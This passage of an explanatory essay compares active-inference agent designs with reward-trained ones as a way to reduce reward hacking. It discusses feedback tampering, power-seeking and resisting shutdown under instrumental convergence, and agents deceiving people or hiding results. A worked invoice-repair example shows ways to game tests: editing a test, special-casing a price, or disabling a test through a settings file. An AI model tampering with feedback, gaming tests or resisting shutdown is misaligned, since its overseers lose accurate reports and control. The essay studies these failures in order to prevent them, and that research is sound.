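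Uncertainty about what someone wants gives an agent a better reason not to tamper than conflicting preferences do. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that tries to satisfy the user's true preferences and treats feedback as evidence about them. Forging positive feedback would only destroy information the agent needs. Under their assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, this agent visits the user as soon as possible.

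The method depends heavily on how the designer models the way feedback relates to preferences. If the robot's model wrongly treats complaints as uninformative, the robot will ignore them. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent with a strong desire for information could interrogate the user forcefully. Uncertainty about the goal removes the agent's reason to falsify feedback, but the designer still has to limit how the agent obtains it.

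### Kiefer on the lack of motivation

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, traces reward hacking to the way digital computers work, which he considers a more basic cause than the choice of objective. In his view, genuine motivation comes from processes inside a living body, where random physical fluctuations help to produce thoughts and actions. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations so that programs run exactly as written. A digital agent therefore has only its encoded objective to motivate it, and Kiefer expects a capable one to exploit that objective in any way it can.

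Kiefer accepts that some alternatives would help a little. He considers a "paperclip stabilizer", which keeps quantities near set points, less threatening than a "paperclip maximizer", which maximises without limit. An objective spread over many local calculations may also be harder to manipulate than a single stored number. But he thinks neither solves the problem, because the agent remains inside a program whose basic rules it has no motive to change. Living things can revise even deep goals, for example by changing their habits. Kiefer attributes this to a general tendency toward variety, or entropy, which he says also usually prevents short-sighted reward hacking.

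The evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. The rats that pressed a button until they forgot to eat were alive, and people become addicted to drugs. Kiefer calls such behaviour pathological in humans, but even if it is, living motivation doesn't reliably prevent it. Gray Swan also found that reward hacking ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% among models that all run on digital hardware, so something other than hardware, presumably training, must account for the difference.

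Everitt and colleagues also describe digital agents with no incentive to change their reward function, and Kiefer accepts that an agent would judge any such change by its current function. Kiefer might still be right about what it takes to have real values, which is his main concern. But his claim does little to help design a safe agent, because he acknowledges that on his account even plankton are deeply aligned with humans.

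### Would active inference agents seek power?

An agent might also seek power or resist being switched off because that helps it reach its goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, since agents with very different goals may find the same means useful. In 2022, Roman Leventov argued that active inference agents would behave this way too. Such an agent tries to keep its expected free energy low, possibly over an unlimited future, and can do this better if it can plan further ahead and carry out its plans. Leventov also worried that an advanced AI might come to see itself as an agent that minimises free energy and put that identity ahead of the preferences its designers gave it.

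The mathematics gives some support to the first part of this argument. Kiefer relates one version of free energy to empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. If a cleaning robot can reliably move to any of four rooms, its empowerment for one move is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If someone locks one of the rooms, its empowerment falls to ln 3 = 1.10 nats. A robot that valued empowerment would prefer the door to stay open, even if it had no work to do in that room. The agents that Da Costa and colleagues studied would tend to prefer this too, because when plans are equally rewarding, they choose the one that keeps more options open.

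How strongly an agent seeks resources or resists being switched off depends on its design. Leventov notes that active inference doesn't specify how far ahead an agent must plan. A cleaning robot that plans only until the end of today's work has little reason to gather resources for next year. The designer could also make the robot strongly prefer to switch off when asked, although it might then try to get people to ask. Separately, Kiefer denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation at any cost, but his argument concerns living agents, so it offers little reassurance about digital ones.

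In the analysis by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that plans with its current preferences and ignores the possibility that they will change has no incentive to protect them from correction. This way of planning could apply to active inference as well as to reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't stop the agent from acquiring resources for its current goal.

Leventov suggested a different precaution, building an AI that can perceive the world only through conversations with people. This would limit what the AI could do directly, but if it preferred to hear that the floor was clean, it could try to persuade people to say so.

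## How such an agent would be designed and tested

Leventov's AI would learn about the world only through conversation. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) also proposes an agent that relies on ordinary language, in this case to hold its beliefs and goals. It is one of the most detailed published designs for an agent without a conventional reward.

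### Wen's design, part by part

The rat in the maze used tables of numbers. Wen replaces each table with sentences that a language model writes and revises. Wen's examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another.

| Part | The rat's version | Wen's version |
|---|---|---|
| Observation model | The odds of finding food in each arm | If the pattern is symmetrical, cells on opposite sides should match |
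| Transition model | Where each move leads | Rotating a pattern turns it by 90 degrees and keeps its structure |
| Preferences | 3 for food, −3 for an empty arm | Find a simple solution that fits every test case |
| Initial beliefs | 50% for each food location | Most puzzles involve geometric changes |

The agent has four kinds of memory. The language model holds general knowledge, the prompt holds current evidence, a searchable store holds past attempts, and a library holds tools and code.

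To choose a plan, the language model compares the candidates in words, first weighing information against preferred outcomes and then ambiguity against risk. It repeats this until both comparisons produce the same ranking. Wen treats the agreement as a check because the formulas behind the two comparisons are equivalent. A disagreement would reveal a mistake, but agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because the same model makes both comparisons and may repeat the same error.

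Many such agents would work in a hierarchy, with human values at the top. Higher agents send preferences to lower ones, which report their errors back. An agent can do a task itself, pass it to an agent with a good record, or advertise for a new one. Wen expects the hierarchy to limit the effects of mistakes, because an error can't spread upward without a higher agent's approval and several agents can check an important decision.

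Each preference has a precision, which Wen describes as the higher agent's confidence in its predictions and preferences. This again mixes how strongly someone wants a result with how sure they are about it. The system also creates agents with different preferences when its errors persist. Wen wants the safety constraints to be unchangeable, but they are text in a prompt, and Wen doesn't explain what would stop a new agent from starting with different text.

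Wen has not built the system and calls the work conceptual. Its main promise is that people could supervise an agent by reading the sentences that state its beliefs and constraints, which helps only if those sentences control what the agent does. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight language models sometimes judged correctly that a rule blocked an action and still preferred to take it. A simple classifier could still find the relevant information in the models' internal states while they were choosing, so they hadn't lost it. When Chen and colleagues altered those states directly, a change that pushed a model's judgement toward "block" affected its choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as a change aimed at the action itself. In one model, however, the preferred action shifted strongly when the written verdict switched between "allow" and "block".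 Written judgements can therefore influence what an agent does, but a designer can't assume that the agent will act on them.

### What researchers have built with language models

Several research groups have built smaller systems with some of these parts. In *Orchestrator* (Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents explore a maze while another agent adjusts their instructions according to a "free energy" score. The system solved up to 100% of medium-difficulty mazes, compared with 11% for the baseline.

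The score has little in common with free energy beyond the name. Beckenbauer and colleagues couldn't get the probabilities that the real formula needs from the language models, so they combined the entropy of the agents' messages with five hand-made measures of inefficient movement, each with a weight of 0.2. They set the thresholds by searching for the values that worked best. One of the five measures is 1 minus the share of moves that return to a dead end. As printed, this inefficiency measure is 1 for an agent that never returns to a dead end and only 0.5 for one that spends half its moves doing so. This may be a misprint, but it shows that a designer can make the same mistakes with such a score as with a hand-written reward.

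*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) describes an agent that keeps explicit probabilities for what a user wants and asks questions when the answers seem useful enough to justify asking. In one experiment, simulated users wanted product descriptions with a particular tone, length and format but didn't say which. An agent that asked no questions passed an automatic check on 1 of 24 test tasks, while an agent tuned to ask the most useful questions passed on 9 and used about twice as many tokens.

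However, the checker did not test for tone, and the researchers had given tone a low weight. With their final settings, the formula makes the agent ask about format and length but never about tone, so it has to guess the tone and will be wrong about half the time. The checker can't detect these errors. Explicit beliefs about the user don't help the agent meet a preference that the measure of success leaves out.

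*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) scores a chatbot's possible actions by what they would reveal about the user and how well the expected response matches a preferred one. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model writes a new statement of its beliefs each time it acts. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a separate world model to estimate the beliefs, while the language model chooses the actions. This separation seems safer because engineers can compare the estimates with what happened instead of trusting the language model's account of itself.

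### Agents that learn what people want

In Wen's design, people write the top-level preferences, but *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that infer them. Such an agent would learn which things exist in its world and how they affect one another. People are part of that world, so the agent would also learn what each person believes and expects. In active inference, expectations also serve as preferences, so the agent would learn what a person wants from what that person expects.

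Da Costa and colleagues define harm to a person as how surprising the information that person receives is under their own model. They use this definition to sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The robot prefers low values of harm and chooses actions by expected free energy, so it also has a reason to ask people how they are and what they plan. Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to obey people, because disobedience surprises people, and to protect itself to some extent, because a broken robot can't prevent harm.

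The definition works badly for people who expect bad outcomes. Suppose a programmer is 90% sure that a repair will fail. By this definition, failure causes −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats of harm, while success causes −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The agent would have to separate what the programmer wants from what they predict, which is the difficulty Kulveit described. The agent could also keep harm, as defined here, low by hiding unexpected results.

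Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. Their robot would also override a person's order if it judged that doing so would leave the person better off. They would therefore restrict such agents until the agents understand people's interests better than people do, but it is unclear how anyone would verify that the agents had reached that point.

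Researchers have built part of this proposal. AXIOM, a program that learns a model of the objects in arcade games, mastered such games within 10,000 steps. When Da Costa and colleagues wrote, no one had built the part needed for alignment, an agent that can represent people whose models differ from its own.

### Robots with layered goals

Layered goals have been most successful in robotics. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household robot with three levels of control. The top level decides which object to move, the middle level chooses how to approach it, and the bottom level controls the wheels and joints. Each level's action becomes the preference of the level below, much as in Powers's control loops. If a grasp fails, the middle level tries another direction.

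| Task | Active inference | Reward-trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a house | 72.5% | 71% |
| Move groceries | 77% | 64% |
| Set a table | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The reward-trained robot practised each of seven skills for 100 million steps. The active inference robot needed no such training, but engineers wrote and tuned its skills by hand and gave it a floor map. It could also retry after a failure, while the other robot went through its skills in a fixed order. The results show that the hierarchy can work, but not how much of the active inference robot's advantage comes from the way it represents goals.

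In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) tested their method on a physical arm that moved balls and a pot lid. The arm succeeded in 70.7% of trials, compared with 24.4% for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. The results were closer on a simulated benchmark, at 37.5% and 34.8%. Neither comparison included a robot trained with reward.

A precision parameter, set by hand, determined whether the arm pursued its goal or explored. At 100, the arm moved a ball to the target, and at 0.0001, it opened the pot to see what was inside. Most failures came from the learned world model, which sometimes predicted that an object would reach its destination even though the gripper had never picked it up.

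### Defining and measuring a goal

Suppose a company asks a software agent to repair a program that calculates invoices. The program rounds some prices wrongly, so one of its 40 tests fails. The agent may edit only the files in one folder, which doesn't contain the tests. Its goals, in order of priority, are to stay within its permissions, preserve what the program already does correctly, and pass the tests.

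The designer first has to decide what each goal is about. *BRAIN* (2026), an agent that divides capacity in a mobile network, has preferences over what it will observe next. For the software agent, the corresponding goal would be a report of 40 passed tests. This is easy to check, but the agent could achieve it without repairing the program. A goal about the state of the program, such as "it rounds every price correctly," is closer to what the company wants, but the agent can only infer whether it has met it. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) allows preferences over both observations and states, and *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) adds a separate term that steers the agent toward preferred states. Permissions are about actions, so a program can check whether the agent followed them by reading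 a log.

Next comes the measure of distance. Suppose the company has 1,000 old invoices, 20 of them with rounding errors. Each of these repairs passes all 40 tests:

| Repair | Permissions | Correct invoices changed (of 980) | Wrong invoices corrected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the failing test | Broken | 0 | 0 |
| Add a special case for the tested price | Kept | 0 | 1 |
| Round every line of the invoice | Kept | 35 | 20 |
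| Correct the rounding rule | Kept | 0 | 20 |

The ranked goals rule out editing the test and rounding every line, but not the special case, which keeps the permissions, changes no correct invoice and passes the tests. Only the last column exposes it, and somebody has to work out the right totals to fill in that column. So ranking the goals doesn't make up for a weak measure of the lowest one.

### Who may change goals and weights

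The agent will read comments, error messages and documentation, some of which may contain instructions. None of this text should be able to change the agent's goals. The designer can store the goals outside the agent's folder, let the user specify which invoices should change and let only the program's owner extend the permissions. The agent can request a change but has to wait for an answer. Wen's higher-level agents could adjust the goals faster, but a fault in one of them would affect every agent below it.

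The designer also has to decide which precisions the agent may learn. The agent can safely learn the precision of its evidence. For example, if a test fails in one of ten runs on unchanged code, a single failure should count for little. The goal weights should not depend on the agent's success, or it could neglect whatever it finds hard.

The balance between acting and investigating can vary within limits. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) uses a precision β between 0 and 1:

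$$J = \beta \times \text{goal value} + (1-\beta) \times \text{information value}$$

Suppose a likely repair has a goal value of 0.4 and no information value, and running a debugger has an information value of 0.6 and no goal value. The agent uses the debugger when β is below 0.6. It would never investigate at β = 1 or repair anything at β = 0. Keeping β between 0.3 and 0.8 allows both, though the designer has to guess suitable limits. The method uses J as a reward for training a language model, so an agent built with a formula from active inference can still use a scalar reward.

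### Resolving conflicts

Suppose the correct repair requires changing a shared file outside the agent's folder. If a weighted sum gives 10 points for the repair and subtracts 5 for breaking a permission, the agent will edit the file. A strict ranking that puts permissions first prevents this only if the language model follows the ranking when choosing an action, and the findings by Chen and colleagues make that doubtful.

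A program outside the language model can enforce the permissions instead. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent whose rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never" and "not until". If the language model chooses an action that breaks a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the model for another. One rule forbids the agent from using its test data during training.

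A filter enforces only the rules it contains. For example, if the software agent is allowed to edit a settings file, it might switch off the failing test there without changing the test itself. The filter may also block every useful repair, in which case the agent should hand the problem to a person. If the filter permits some repairs, the agent can rule out any that break a further limit, such as leaving correct invoices unchanged, and choose the remaining repair that passes the most tests.

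### When to stop and when to ask

Dutta and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether to gather more information before acting. It is worthwhile if

$$R(q) - \mathbb{E}[R(q')] > \lambda c$$

R(q) is the expected loss from the best decision under the agent's current beliefs q, and q′ is its beliefs after it gets the new information. The cost of getting the information is c, and its weight λ is 1 here.

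Suppose half of the agent's repairs are correct, and a wrong one passes the 40 tests 30% of the time. A repair that passes is then 0.5/0.65 = 77% likely to be correct. If submitting a wrong repair carries a loss of 10 and handing the problem to a person carries a loss of 3, submitting now has an expected loss of 2.31. The agent could first run the repair on randomly generated invoices, which would expose 90% of wrong repairs. Not counting the check itself, this lowers the expected loss by 1.45, to 0.85. If the repair passes, a second check of the same kind would lower the expected loss by only 0.18. If each check adds a loss of 0.5, the agent runs one check and submits the repair if it passes.

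The rule prevents endless checking but depends on accurate estimates. If wrong repairs pass more often than the agent believes, it will stop too early. A fixed budget needs no such estimates. Wen's example is an agent that puts a puzzle aside after 15 minutes and a million tokens. However, a budget can run out just before the work is finished.

The same rule applies when the agent is unsure of its goal. For example, the company may not have said whether half a cent should round up or to the nearest even cent. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and asking a question as a loss of 0.5. If the agent is 80% sure that it should round up, guessing has an expected loss of 2, so it should ask. If it is 97% sure, the expected loss is 0.3, so it should round up and report its assumption.

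*Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) describes a system that asks questions in this way. One component treats a simulated user's target as unknown and picks the most informative question, while another moves the arm. The method works only if the list of possible targets includes the real one. Language models also aren't very good at choosing questions. When Dutta and colleagues tested seven leading models on guessing games, the models needed more questions than the best strategy.

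### A fair comparison with a reward-trained agent

None of the experiments above tests whether these designs reduce reward hacking. To find out, researchers could give two copies of one language model the same repair tasks. They would train one copy with a reward for passing the visible tests and build the other into an agent with the three ranked goals. Both would need the same tools, written instructions and total computation. Otherwise the ranked agent might do better because it had more information, like the laboratory assistant that Wen gave a preference about spills.

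The permission filter needs to be tested separately from the ranked goals, because engineers can add one to a reward-trained agent too. Testing both agents with and without the filter would show whether the ranked goals add any benefit beyond the filter's.

The visible measure should contain faults the researchers know about. For example, the tests could cover only one of the prices the program rounds wrongly, and the scoring program could read its results from a file the agent can edit. A hidden check would run each repair on new invoices with known totals and search the log for permission violations. Nobody tuning the agents should see these results before the end.

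The researchers should also vary how hard each agent optimises, as Gao and colleagues did with reward models, for instance by having it choose the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 repairs. If more optimisation lowers the hidden score of the reward-trained agent but not that of the ranked one, the design has helped. If it lowers both, the ranked goals are probably another faulty measure. The researchers would need about 430 tasks per group, compared with the 24 in the product description test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in cheating from 10% of tasks to 5%.

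Wen also suggests measuring how well an agent responds to correction during a task and whether its constraints drift under pressure to perform. Researchers could test the response to correction by changing the rounding rule halfway through a task. Wen would also score how human-like the agent's written reasoning is, but that is a poor measure of safety if the reasoning doesn't control the agent's actions.

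### Practical obstacles

A planning agent needs an accurate world model. The software agent has an advantage over a robot here, since it can run a repair on a copy of the program and see what happens. But a copy won't show, for example, whether customers' own software depends on the old rounding.

Planning also takes a lot of computation. With 20 possible actions per step, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million five-step sequences. For uncertain settings, *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) calls for planners that also prepare for different observations, which requires even more computation. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), existing methods usually rely on specialised procedures such as tree search or dynamic programming. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes how planning could instead use the same kind of inference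 as perception.

Fujii and Murata reduced the computation needed by having their robot choose among 64 learned chunks of behaviour. Evaluating all of them took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 for the usual step-by-step prediction. However, this limits the robot to behaviour similar to its demonstrations. Wen warns that reasoning in language may multiply the possibilities so much that the added computation cancels the safety benefits.

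The hardest dependence to remove is on language models trained with rewards. A model that learned to exploit weak tests may keep doing so inside an agent with better goals, and describe the result as a real repair. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in simple grid worlds, where models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. A separate program can store the probabilities and enforce the permissions, but the language model still determines which repairs and questions that program evaluates.
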